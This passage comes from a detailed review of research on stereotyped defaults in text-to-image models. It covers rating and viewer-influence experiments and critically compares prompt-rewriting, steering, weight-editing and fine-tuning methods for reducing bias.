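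Besides changing the stereotype, the rewriting also often replaced one person with a group, or a village with a city, and participants may have liked or disliked those changes for their own sake. Their preferences could also shift during the interview. One participant thought that a set of light-skinned, Western-looking women matched "a beautiful person", but preferred a more varied set after seeing it.

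#### Satisfaction is not the same as faithfulness

Simonen and colleagues ran a small experiment as part of their study of default images, the stock pictures that Midjourney returns for unrelated prompts. They showed 48 people four images, each with a prompt, and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. For two of the images, they had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word before generating the picture, so each image lacked something in the displayed prompt.

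| Image shown with the prompt | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Woman with a raven on her head, but the raven is missing | 4.9 |
| Picture with its leaves and flowers noticeably missing | 2.6 |
| Picture that matches its prompt | 4.6 |
| Default image for a prompt the model didn't know | 2.4 |

The default image scored badly. The picture of the woman without her raven would have failed a simple check for the bird, but it scored at least as well as the picture that matched its prompt. The study doesn't show whether people overlooked the missing raven or just didn't mind, and with only one image per condition, the picture's general appeal could account for much of its score. The participants also hadn't written the prompts, so they had no picture of their own in mind. Even so, an average of 4.9 doesn't mean that an image contains everything the prompt asked for.

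Ratings are an even weaker measure of faithfulness when the prompt leaves a detail open. If raters score a male engineer above a female one for the prompt "an engineer", the difference must come from their expectations or from how attractive they find the picture, since both pictures fit the prompt. A developer who treats the score as a measure of prompt following would wrongly conclude that the picture of the man was more accurate.

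This becomes a bigger problem when developers tune a model on such judgments. Suppose raters prefer one kind of picture to another in a share $a$ of comparisons. In a standard idealised model of preference tuning, the odds that the model draws the preferred kind are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{k}$$

where $k$ is larger when the developer tunes more strongly. If the model originally drew both kinds equally often, raters preferred one in 55% of comparisons and $k$ was 10, the preferred kind would rise to 88% of the output. A slight majority taste can therefore become a strong default, at the expense of the 45% who wanted the other picture.

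Whether preference tuning strengthens or weakens stereotypes depends on the raters. Barve and colleagues' raters chose the less stereotyped images slightly more often, so tuning on their choices would probably not strengthen the stereotypes. The preference tuning of video models described earlier also did not always make the output more male.

### People who see the pictures without asking for them

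Many people who see a generated picture didn't write the prompt. They come across it in an advertisement or a colleague's presentation and can't tell which details the model filled in. Three research groups have run randomised experiments on whether stereotyped pictures change what such viewers believe, but only two used generated images.

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 423 Americans each looked up 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture from Google Images or a description from Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. All participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They also took an Implicit Association Test on whether they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts, and repeated it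 three days later.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Participants first saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times with different photographs. They then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. A control group saw abstract fractal patterns instead of the generated pictures.

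AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, studied another problem, that a model may make members of one group look too alike. They found that Stable Diffusion XL's faces varied most for white people and least for Middle Eastern people. In four preregistered experiments, some participants saw six generated faces and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards after seeing six bearded Middle Eastern men. Others saw more varied faces from retrained versions of the model, and a separate group of 135 answered each question without seeing any pictures.

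| Experiment | Pictures | Change in viewers | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilbeault and colleagues, ratings | Google Images, not generated | Gender associations 0.06 stronger than in the text or control group | During the task |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, implicit test | Google Images, not generated | Score 0.11 higher than in the control group | Right after the task; still higher after three days |
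| Glickman and Sharot | Stable Diffusion | Choice of white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%; with fractals it went from 28.4% to 27.3% | Right after viewing |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Higher estimates for men in three professions, beards and head coverings; no significant change for white people in three professions | Right after viewing |

All three studies assigned people to groups at random, so they are good evidence that pictures can shift viewers' answers in the short term. The measured effects are modest. A difference of 0.06 is 3% of the slider's length. In the study by Glickman and Sharot, the choice of white men rose by about seven percentage points more than in the control group, a medium-sized effect of 0.46 standard deviations. But the interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be very small. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different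 task found the effect again.

The evidence for lasting change is much weaker. Glickman and Sharot say it is an open question whether the effect endures. Only Guilbeault and colleagues tested people again, three days later, and they used only the implicit test. They call its results "suggestive" because its scores were less stable across their studies. The difference between people who had looked up pictures and those who had looked up text was not statistically significant even on the first day. Science News Explores cites the three-day result in its article on AI image generators without mentioning that the pictures came from a search engine.

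Some of the short-term change may also come from the experimental setup. AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants to describe the facial hair of six men, then asked what percentage of such men have beards. Participants who had just described six beards may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or reasonably treated the six men as a sample. The researchers counted lower estimates as less biased without comparing them with the true percentages. Varied pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments, but some of the lower estimates could have been less accurate.

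Telling people that AI made the images didn't seem to reduce the images' influence. In the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, answers did not differ significantly between people told that AI had made the images and people told that an artist had. Participants in the financial manager experiment knew the pictures were generated, and their choices still shifted.

People may not notice the influence either. In a different experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants judged the direction of moving dots with advice from either an accurate or a biased algorithm. Both algorithms changed participants' judgments by about the same amount, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The task did not involve social stereotypes, so the result is only indirect evidence about pictures of people.

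None of these experiments isolates the harm that image generators add, because the control groups saw fractals, unrelated material or no pictures. An advertiser who doesn't generate a picture will probably use an ordinary photograph, and ordinary photographs are skewed too. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues found that Google's image results averaged about 57.5% men, compared with 54% in US census data. To measure the added effect, researchers would have to show one group generated pictures and another the photographs they replace.

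## Can better wording fix it?

Asking for variety is harder than asking for a woman doctor, because the user has no single detail to name. Users can add a general request for diversity to the prompt, and developers can have a language model rewrite the prompt or the system prompt. These remedies change only the text, not the image model.

### Asking for diversity

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, tried this on three early models. They extended prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" with "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender". If a model draws $m_k$ men and $w_k$ women for profession $k$, their measure of skew is

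$$\frac{\sum_k |m_k - w_k|}{\sum_k (m_k + w_k)}$$

The skew is 0 if every profession has an even split of men and women, and 1 if each profession has only men or only women. With CLIP labelling the images, the added words reduced the skew in all three models, for example from 0.84 to 0.71 in Stable Diffusion.

However, moral statements unrelated to gender sometimes reduced the skew more than the words about gender did. Adding "if compassion is the basis of morality" reduced the skew of DALL-E mini (an open imitation of DALL-E) from 0.90 to 0.71, while the words about gender reduced it only to 0.80. When people labelled Stable Diffusion's images, "if honesty is the best policy" reduced the skew from 0.82 to 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the words about gender. They labelled only images of doctors and police officers, so a few images could account for that gap. Still, some of the effect may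 come from making a familiar prompt unfamiliar. Stable Diffusion's average number of usable pictures per profession also fell from 8.5 to 3. Bansal and colleagues don't recommend the method as a practical remedy.

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested a more direct instruction on five newer models: "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes". Each model drew a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, each ten times with the instruction and ten times without it. The table averages the results over the five occupations.

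| Model | Women, plain prompt | Women, with instruction | Distance from 50%, plain prompt | Distance from 50%, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 points | 30 points |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |
| All five | 52% | 75% | 37 | 37 |

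The instruction produced many more women but didn't bring the average occupation any closer to an even split. Grok-2 drew only men as CEOs and software engineers without the instruction, and only women with it. Three of the models drew only women as nurses either way. Race also flipped in places. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. Ten images are too few to interpret small changes, but chance can't explain a switch from none to all ten.

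One likely reason is that the instruction describes a set of pictures, while the model draws one picture at a time. In Raza and colleagues' example code, each request returns a single image. The model draws each CEO without access to the previous pictures, so it can't balance men and women across the batch. At best, the word "diversity" changes the odds for each picture, and if the model associates that word with women, the batch may show far more women than men.

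### Adjectives that change who appears

Users can also change a default without meaning to. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, asked six open models for portraits of five kinds of hospital worker, adding "corporate", "beautiful", "aesthetic", "neutral" or no adjective. They generated 100 images for each combination, 15,000 in total, and labelled gender by hand. These examples show how much the effect varies between models:

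| Model and role | Men, no adjective | "Corporate" | "Beautiful" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17% | 67% | 5% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, paramedic | 82% | 72% | 20% | 70% |
| HiDream-I1, hospital director | 72% | 25% | 15% | 46% |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All six models, nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Vandewiele and colleagues' counts support their conclusion that "beautiful" favours women, but not their conclusion that "corporate" favours men. Leaving out nurses, the counts cover 24 combinations of model and role. Compared with no adjective, "beautiful" lowered the share of men in 18 of them and never raised it. "Corporate" raised it in seven, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in seven. The evidence that "corporate" favours men comes largely from FLUX.1-dev, where it raised the share of men in all four roles.

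A user who adds "beautiful" to get a more attractive picture may therefore also change the person's gender. Even adding "neutral" lowered the share of men among HiDream's hospital directors from 72% to 46%. But none of these words produced a male nurse in 3,000 images, and Qwen-Image's results hardly changed except for paramedics. Adding adjectives is therefore an unreliable way to weaken a strong default.

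### Replacing one default with another

In their audit of objects, Choi and colleagues also tried to remove the differences between products "for men" and "for women", and between other pairs of groups. They added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas, which had shown some of the largest differences. They then measured how much the objects differed between groups, and how often each group's objects had the same few colours, shapes and other attributes.

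| Model | Change in difference between groups | Change in concentration within a group |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image 1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

A useful fix would lower both numbers, as happened with FLUX.2 Pro. With GPT Image 1, the cars for men and women became more alike mainly because the model drew nearly the same car for everyone. Suppose a model draws only black cars for men and only pink cars for women, and the added words make it draw only silver cars for both. An audit that measured only the difference between the groups would count this as a complete success, even though each user still gets a single fixed design.

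The reduction in differences was statistically significant, but the overall change in concentration was not, so the evidence that the objects became more uniform is weaker. A milder request, "with a wide range of styles", reduced the differences by 11.6%, hardly more than the 10.6% from changing "for women" to "designed for women", which adds no request for variety.

### Writing a new system prompt for each request

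FairPro, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the developer's fixed system prompt with one written for the user's request. Their diagnosis was that the default system prompt contributes to stereotypes, although removing it barely changed the pictures. The method works as follows:

1. The language model that is already part of the image system receives the user's prompt, such as "a female data engineer", and a fixed set of instructions.
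2. The instructions tell it to work out which stereotypes, cultural assumptions or lack of variety the original system prompt might lead to.
3. It then writes a new system prompt to counter these problems. This should keep whatever the user specified and encourage variety only in the rest. The engineer stays a woman, but her age, ethnicity and appearance can vary.
4. The language model reads the user's original prompt again, now together with the new system prompt, and passes the resulting embeddings to the unchanged image generator.

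Writing the new system prompt takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5% to the time per image for Qwen-Image and 23% for the faster SANA1.5.

Across all levels of prompt detail, FairPro reduced the average bias score (0 for equal shares, 1 for no variety) from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA1.5. For gender alone, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. If every prompt had the same split between men and women, the more common gender's share would have fallen from about 95% to about 87%, which is still a strong default. The age score hardly changed (0.978 to 0.958).

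Park and colleagues also compared FairPro with simpler changes, using prompts that named only an occupation:

| Change to the text | Bias score, Qwen-Image | Bias score, SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

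A fixed fairness instruction made both models slightly more biased, so most of FairPro's benefit seems to come from reasoning about each prompt. The comparison with rewriting the user's prompt is less convincing, because a better rewriter might have done as well as FairPro. In the example given, the rewriter turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which asks for varied settings, not varied people.

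FairPro barely changed GenEval scores, which went from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image and from 0.785 to 0.784 for SANA1.5. This is good evidence that the new system prompts don't damage the models' general ability to draw the right objects in the right numbers and colours, but much weaker evidence about prompts for people, which GenEval largely doesn't test. On the occupation prompts, the similarity between prompt and image stayed at 0.277 for Qwen-Image but fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA1.5, the model with the larger reduction in bias.

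The size of the benefit also depends on the measurement. Two other judges also found a reduction for both models, but with a different set of age categories, Qwen-Image's score barely changed (0.728 to 0.727). Park and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences between the methods may not repeat.

### Varied across prompts, but not within them

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the user's prompt using a list of about 1,200 facts. Some record a stereotype, some state its opposite, and others describe non-Western clothing and customs. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using the five facts closest to it, then scores the new version for bias, inclusiveness and cultural fit. The method accepts the new version if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 and its similarity in meaning to the original is at least 0.80. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times, and then uses the last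 attempt even if that fails the test.

The scoring step uses only text, so an accepted prompt may still produce stereotyped pictures. To measure bias in the pictures, the study generated ten images for each of 100 prompts and reported bias within each prompt and across all prompts pooled. In a comparison with MinorityPrompt, an earlier method, on Stable Diffusion, racial bias fell by 0.140 when pooled but by only 0.037 within prompts. In a comparison with another method, PreciseDebias, pooled bias fell by 0.13 for race and 0.07 for gender, but bias within prompts hardly changed (0.00 and +0.01).

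One would expect this if rewriting often assigns each prompt a new fixed type of person. Suppose a model draws only white engineers and only white teachers. If the rewritten prompts produce only Black engineers and still only white teachers, the pooled images are evenly split, but every request for an engineer still produces the same kind of person. *KG-FairDiff* gives an example where the rewriter adds "male" and "middle-aged" to a prompt that specified neither, and acknowledges this as a limitation. All ten images for that prompt would be generated with those same words added.

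The labelling program also found 395 fewer faces after rewriting, so the people labelled before and after may not be fully comparable. The study reports improvements on most of the eight generators tested, but some worse results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Does the rewriter need to know the stereotype?

Dai and colleagues tested this with the neutral prompts from IMPLICIT-Bench. They had the language model Qwen3-VL rewrite each prompt to make the image less stereotypical while keeping the subject and scene. They varied how much information about the stereotype they gave it. Without any, it turned "A mover helping with relocation" into a description of a professional mover in work clothes, which didn't address gender. When told that the stereotype was about men and women, it added "regardless of gender".

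A rewritten prompt can reduce stereotypes simply by producing a different scene, so the study combines the two concerns in one score:

$$S = 100 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_i\left[Y_i\left(1 - \frac{b_i}{5}\right)\right]$$

For image $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 if the image still fits the original prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and $b_i$ is the stereotype score from 0 to 5. A picture that shows a mover helping with relocation and has a stereotype score of 4 gets $100 \times 1 \times (1 - 4/5) = 20$ points. If rewriting the prompt lowers the stereotype score to 1, the new picture gets 80. If the new picture shows somebody reading in a park, it gets 0 even if it has no stereotypes, because it no longer fits the original prompt.

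| What the rewriter knew | Average stereotype score | Images that fit the prompt | Combined score | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 | – |
| Nothing | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 | −0.8 (−2.0 to +0.2) |
| The closest stereotype in a list | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 | +2.9 (+1.7 to +4.1) |
| The closest, with the right one removed from the list | 2.97 | 73.9% | 26.2 | −1.2 (−2.3 to −0.2) |
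| The right stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 | +8.6 (+7.2 to +10.1) |

The gain depended mostly on knowing the right stereotype. The automatic search found it for only 40% of the prompts, which largely explains the small gain of 2.9 points. If those prompts gain 8.6 points and the other 60% lose 1.2, the average gain is $0.4 \times 8.6 - 0.6 \times 1.2 \approx 2.7$.

A stereotype from a similar prompt is a poor substitute for the relevant one. For a prompt about a long-serving army commander, the relevant contrast was between intimidating and kind. With that entry removed, the search returned the contrast between smart and scruffy clothes, which doesn't help the rewriter describe the commander's manner. Any method that relies on a list has this problem, because new prompts will bring up stereotypes that nobody has recorded.

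Even the gain from knowing the right stereotype depends on which model scores the images. Qwen3-VL both wrote the new prompts and scored the images, so its scores may have been biased towards its own prompts. Dai and colleagues had another model, InternVL3, score the stereotypes again for 297 of the scenes. With the right stereotype supplied, rewriting changed the combined score by −1.9 points (interval −5.6 to +1.6) under InternVL3, compared with +6.1 under Qwen3-VL on the same images. None of the methods they rechecked had a significant gain under InternVL3.

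InternVL3's average stereotyping score did fall slightly after rewriting, from 1.65 to 1.42. But its scores for the original images were already low, which left little room for improvement, and fewer images fitted the prompt after rewriting. Its scores also correlated less strongly with human ratings than Qwen3-VL's did (0.46 against 0.76). The disagreement therefore makes the 8.6 points an uncertain estimate, but it doesn't show that rewriting fails.

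### When the missing detail is known

If a developer knows which detail a prompt leaves open, the rewriter can fill in that detail separately for each image. It could put "a woman mover" in half of the prompts and "a man mover" in the other half. No single picture then has to show diversity, but the method works only as well as the model follows the prompts.

In the scenes where Qwen-Image's defaults were strongest, it succeeded on 97.3% of requests for the stereotype and 53.5% of requests for the opposite. If a rewriter split its requests evenly in those scenes, about 27% of the images would show the opposite and 64% would show the stereotype. To get equal numbers of each, it would have to request the opposite in about 81% of images. These figures are based on averages, so the same ratio would overshoot in some scenes and have no effect in others, such as the one where Qwen-Image never drew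 the woman mover.

Choosing a value for each image also helps little when words don't convey the detail to the model. Several models, for example, placed clock hands correctly only when given a drawing.

When nobody knows which detail matters, the rewriter has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the picture fit the prompt less well without weakening the stereotype. FairPro's results suggest that a language model can guess some common stereotypes about people from the prompt alone. But FairPro's instructions already point the model to demographic and cultural assumptions, so they offer little help with other defaults, such as drawing a wine glass partly full.

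## Can the model itself be corrected?

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the image model's associations. Researchers have also tried to change what happens inside the model by steering the picture while it forms, shifting the prompt's embedding, editing or retraining the weights, and turning down single features in the network's activations. These changes can weaken a default without adding words to the prompt, but they may also affect prompts in which the user has already stated the detail. For example, a fix that makes the model show more movers as women could undo a request for "a man mover".

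### Steering the picture while it forms

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, developed an early method of this kind for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It relies on a lookup table of known biases. If the prompt contains "firefighter", the table supplies two descriptions, "female person" and "male person", and a virtual coin flip decides which one to promote. At each denoising step, the sampler then adds a push to the usual guided noise estimate $\tilde{\epsilon}$. In simplified form:

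$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{fair}} = \tilde{\epsilon} + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_+) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_-)\big]$$

Here $e_+$ is the embedding of the promoted description, $e_-$ is the embedding of the suppressed description, and $s$ sets the strength. The network runs about four times per step instead of twice.

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on 150 occupations and counted a share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. The median share moved into that range both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female, though some individual occupations still fell outside it. Each picture's layout mostly stayed the same. "Dishwasher" was hard to correct, probably because the word also means a machine.

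The method flips an even coin separately for each image, so a user who generates four pictures still has a one in eight chance of getting four people of the same gender. A developer can replace the even coin with a 70/30 one.

The table could also interfere with explicit requests. "A woman firefighter" contains the word that triggers the correction, so the correction would push half of those images toward showing a man unless the developer adds an exception for prompts that name a gender.

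*FairGen* (2025), by Kang and colleagues, also intervenes during generation, and lets the developer set any target distribution. According to Smith and colleagues, it checks the half-formed image and corrects it if it is drifting toward a biased result. They warn that such methods slow generation considerably because they calculate extra gradients at each step.

### Shifting the prompt's embedding

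A cheaper option is to change the embedding once, before generation starts. Dai and colleagues tried this on Qwen-Image with the neutral prompts from IMPLICIT-Bench. They encoded an anti-stereotype text $t_a$ and a stereotype text $t_s$, and added the difference to the embedding $e$ of the neutral prompt:

$$e' = e + \alpha d, \qquad d = \text{Enc}(t_a) - \text{Enc}(t_s)$$

Suppose one number in the embedding tracked gender, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and "a mover" had −0.8. Then $d$ would be 2. With $\alpha = 1$ the mover's number would rise to 1.2, and with $\alpha = 2$ to 3.2, well outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. Large shifts do seem to make images less likely to fit the prompt. In every version tested, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 lowered both the stereotype score and the share of images that fit the prompt.

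The table shows Dai and colleagues' results with $\alpha = 2$ when they supplied the right stereotype. The combined score, which they also used for rewriting, credits an image only if it still fits the prompt.

| Texts used to find the direction | Average stereotype score (0–5) | Images that fit the prompt | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.39 | 87.5% | – |
| Short records ("mover, has_gender, man") | 2.79 | 74.7% | +2.0 |
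| The two attributes alone ("man", "woman") | 2.18 | 71.0% | +7.9 |
| The two explicit prompts | 1.99 | 67.5% | +9.5 |
| Two scenes written by a language model | 1.01 | 23.2% | −12.6 |

The last version reduced stereotypes the most but was the least useful, because it usually changed the scene as well. For the mover, the language model had written about a strong man lifting heavy boxes and a confident woman in a hard hat directing a team. These texts also differ in clothing and activity, so steering along the difference between them changes much more than gender.

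Steering improved results by at most 9.5 points, close to the 8.6 points from rewriting the prompt with the same information, and rewriting kept more images on topic (80.4%). When the method had to look up the stereotype in a list, steering gained at most 1.8 points. When the list lacked the right entry, every version did worse than no steering.

As with rewriting, the gains from steering depend on the judge. With InternVL3 as the judge, steering still lowered the stereotype score, but the version based on the explicit prompts changed the combined score by −2.5 points (interval −6.0 to +0.9). With the original judge, the change on the same images was +13.5 points.

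The combined score also rewards replacing one default with another. Steering always pushes toward the opposite of the stereotype, so if it worked perfectly, every mover would be a woman, and the score would count that as a complete success. A developer who wanted a mix would have to steer only some images, or reverse the direction at random as in Fair Diffusion.

Dai and colleagues steered only neutral prompts. Qwen-Image failed to draw "a woman mover", so adding the same direction to that prompt would test whether steering can also correct images that contradict the prompt.

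#### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, take the information about a person's group out of the embedding. Their method, for Stable Diffusion 3, works as follows:

1. It encodes a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", with a label for each group.
2. It looks for a projection $P$ that keeps as much of the variation between prompts as possible but drops whatever distinguishes the groups:

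$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\; -\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma P) + \lambda \lVert BP \rVert_F^2$$

 $\Sigma$ describes how the embeddings vary, $B$ holds the average direction of each group, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise group information.

3. It applies the projection to the embedding of each new prompt. If an embedding had just two numbers, −0.8 for gender and 0.5 for the job, the result would be close to 0 and 0.5.
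4. It adds back a random amount of a group's direction. Without this step, the model tends to draw people with an androgynous look.

The test used 100 occupations with 12 images each. The fairness score is 1 if all groups have equal shares and 0 if everyone belongs to the same group.

| Method | Gender fairness | Match with prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
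| "Please avoid gender bias" added to the prompt | 0.292 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| A gender named in each prompt, in equal numbers | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

For two groups, a score of 0.167 corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8, and 0.56 to about 72 to 28. The remaining skew is probably smaller than 72 to 28. If the study scored each occupation's 12 images separately, even a model that drew men and women with equal probability would average only about 0.77, because 12 images usually wouldn't split evenly.

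For race, the fairness score rose from 0.193 to 0.389. Correcting both at once gave 0.537 for gender and 0.320 for race.

Naming the gender in each prompt worked better than FairImagen on fairness and image quality, and almost as well on matching the prompt. Fu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because someone has to write the prompts by hand. A language model can now do the rewriting, so that objection is weaker.

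Fu and colleagues also tried prompts that imply a man, such as "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". FairImagen still drew mostly men, while naming a gender in each prompt added women. They count this in favour of their method, but it doesn't test explicit requests. A projection that removed gender completely would also remove it from "a woman mover". The images of kings suggest that some gender information remains, but users need to know whether enough remains when they state a gender.

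### Editing an assumption in the weights

Steering has to be repeated for every picture. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, change the model once. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt that leaves a detail to the model's default ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that specifies a different one ("a pack of blue roses"). After the edit, the model draws blue roses when the user asks only for roses.

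TIME changes the cross-attention layers, where the developing picture takes in information from the words. In each of these layers, one matrix turns a word's embedding into a key, which determines where in the picture the word matters. Another turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. For the value matrix $W$, TIME finds a new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W\rVert^2$$

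where $c_i$ is the embedding of a word in the source prompt and $v_i^*$ is the value that the old matrix gives the same word in the destination prompt. The first term makes "roses" behave like the "roses" in "blue roses", and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. The key matrix gets the same treatment. Because this is a least-squares problem, the answer comes from a formula and needs no training:

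$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Suppose each of these quantities were a single number. The old weight is 1 and the embedding of "roses" is 2, so its value is 2. The value from the blue roses is 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weight is $(1 + 3 \times 2)/(1 + 2^2) = 1.4$, and the value of "roses" becomes 2.8, close to that of the blue roses. But the value of "poppies", whose embedding is 1.5, also rises, from 1.5 to 2.1. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an edit mainly affects words whose embeddings point in a similar direction to that of the edited word, but it still changes words it was not meant to change.

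An edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2% of the weights. Across 104 edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model drew the new attribute in 88% of images for the source prompt, up from 10.5%, and in 69% of images for related prompts that should also change. If the edit makes dogs green, for example, puppies should also turn green, but cats shouldn't. For prompts whose images should not have changed, the share of correct images fell from 90% to 68%. General measures of image quality hardly changed, so checking only those would miss this damage.

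#### Professions

Orgad and colleagues aimed for an even gender mix, so they adjusted $\lambda$ separately for each of 35 professions until the edit balanced men and women on a validation prompt. On other prompts, the average distance from an even split fell from 28.5 to 14 percentage points. The edit overshot for some professions, taking teachers from 85% women to 35% and lawyers from 29% to 62%.

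Editing all 35 professions at once worked much less well, leaving an average distance of 24 points, because each edit disturbed the others. For instance, an edit that made more of the pictured software developers women also changed the pictures of CEOs.

After the edits, the model still followed most explicit requests for a gender. After edits toward men, requests for "a female" member of the profession produced women in 99.7% of images, compared with 100% before. After edits toward women, success on the matching requests for men fell from 94% to 88.4%. This is some of the only evidence on whether a default affects prompt following, because the researchers changed the default and then measured how often the model followed requests. It suggests a small effect in one old model, though editing the weights could also affect prompt following in other ways.

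#### A list of things to leave alone

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, reduce the side effects by adding a list $P$ of concepts to preserve alongside the list $E$ of concepts to edit:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_{i \in E}\lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$$

In the one-number example, trying to preserve "poppies" gives a new weight of 1.32, so poppies move to 1.98 instead of 2.1 and roses reach only 2.64. A single number can't fully satisfy both aims, but a matrix with hundreds of dimensions can often come close.

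To balance professions, the method generates test images, measures the current mix of groups and nudges each profession toward the missing ones. Once a profession is within five points of its target, the method adds it to the preserve list so that later edits don't change it.

Across the same number of professions, the average distance from an even split fell from 33.5 to 11 points. Gandikota and colleagues measured 22 points for TIME, and 15.5 for TIME with their preserve list added. Orgad and colleagues themselves reported 14 points for TIME when editing one profession at a time, which makes the gap look smaller. The two papers start from different baselines, so these figures aren't directly comparable, and Smith and colleagues note that the field still has no standard benchmark for mitigation. The more reliable advantage of the newer method is that it can correct many professions together.

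This kind of correction still changes concepts one at a time, while prompts combine them. Gandikota and colleagues found that 50% of the pictures for "person" showed men, compared with 88% for "successful person". The share was 48% for "a black person" and 96% for "a native american person". Adding more Native Americans to the pictures of a profession could therefore also make those pictures more male.

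Both methods rely on a feature of older models, in which the keys and values for a word don't depend on the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image process text and image together, and the representation of each word changes from layer to layer. Developers would have to adapt the edits for these models, and the success rates from 2023 may not carry over.

### Training toward a chosen mix

Fine-tuning is slower than a formula but can aim directly at the mix of finished pictures. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion in this way:

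1. The model draws a batch of images for a prompt, and a classifier estimates, for example, the probability that each face is a woman's.
2. The method draws a random set of labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the images so that the total change needed is as small as possible. It averages the assignments over many such draws.
3. Training pushes each image toward its most frequent label, but skips images for which no label is frequent enough.
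4. Other terms in the loss penalise changes to the rest of the picture and unrealistic faces.

Suppose a model generates four images of engineers who all look like men, and the target is half women. The method repeatedly draws four labels at random from that target and assigns any "woman" labels to the images that already look most like women. The image most likely to show a woman gets that label unless all four labels are "man", so it gets it 94% of the time. The second image gets it 69% of the time, the third 31% and the fourth 6%. If the method required 80% agreement, it would push the first image toward a woman, keep the last one a man and ignore the two in the middle.

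A model can be trained toward unequal shares. Shen and colleagues trained one toward 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. Changing only the text encoder gave the best trade-off between bias and image quality. Even training just five embeddings, placed in front of every prompt, greatly reduced gender bias. The correction also worked in contexts not covered by the training prompts, such as an oil painting of a philosopher reading.

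However, the training target depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier often mistakes short-haired women for men, the model can reach the target by drawing women with long hair. Developers also have to exclude prompts that state a gender from the balancing step, or the training will teach the model to ignore the stated gender.

Jiang and colleagues' 2025 method is also called FairGen but is separate from the one by Kang and colleagues. Dai and colleagues list Jiang's method among those that add new objectives or modules during training, but they tested only rewriting and steering, so their results don't show whether newer training methods do better on the same scenes.

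### Turning down internal features

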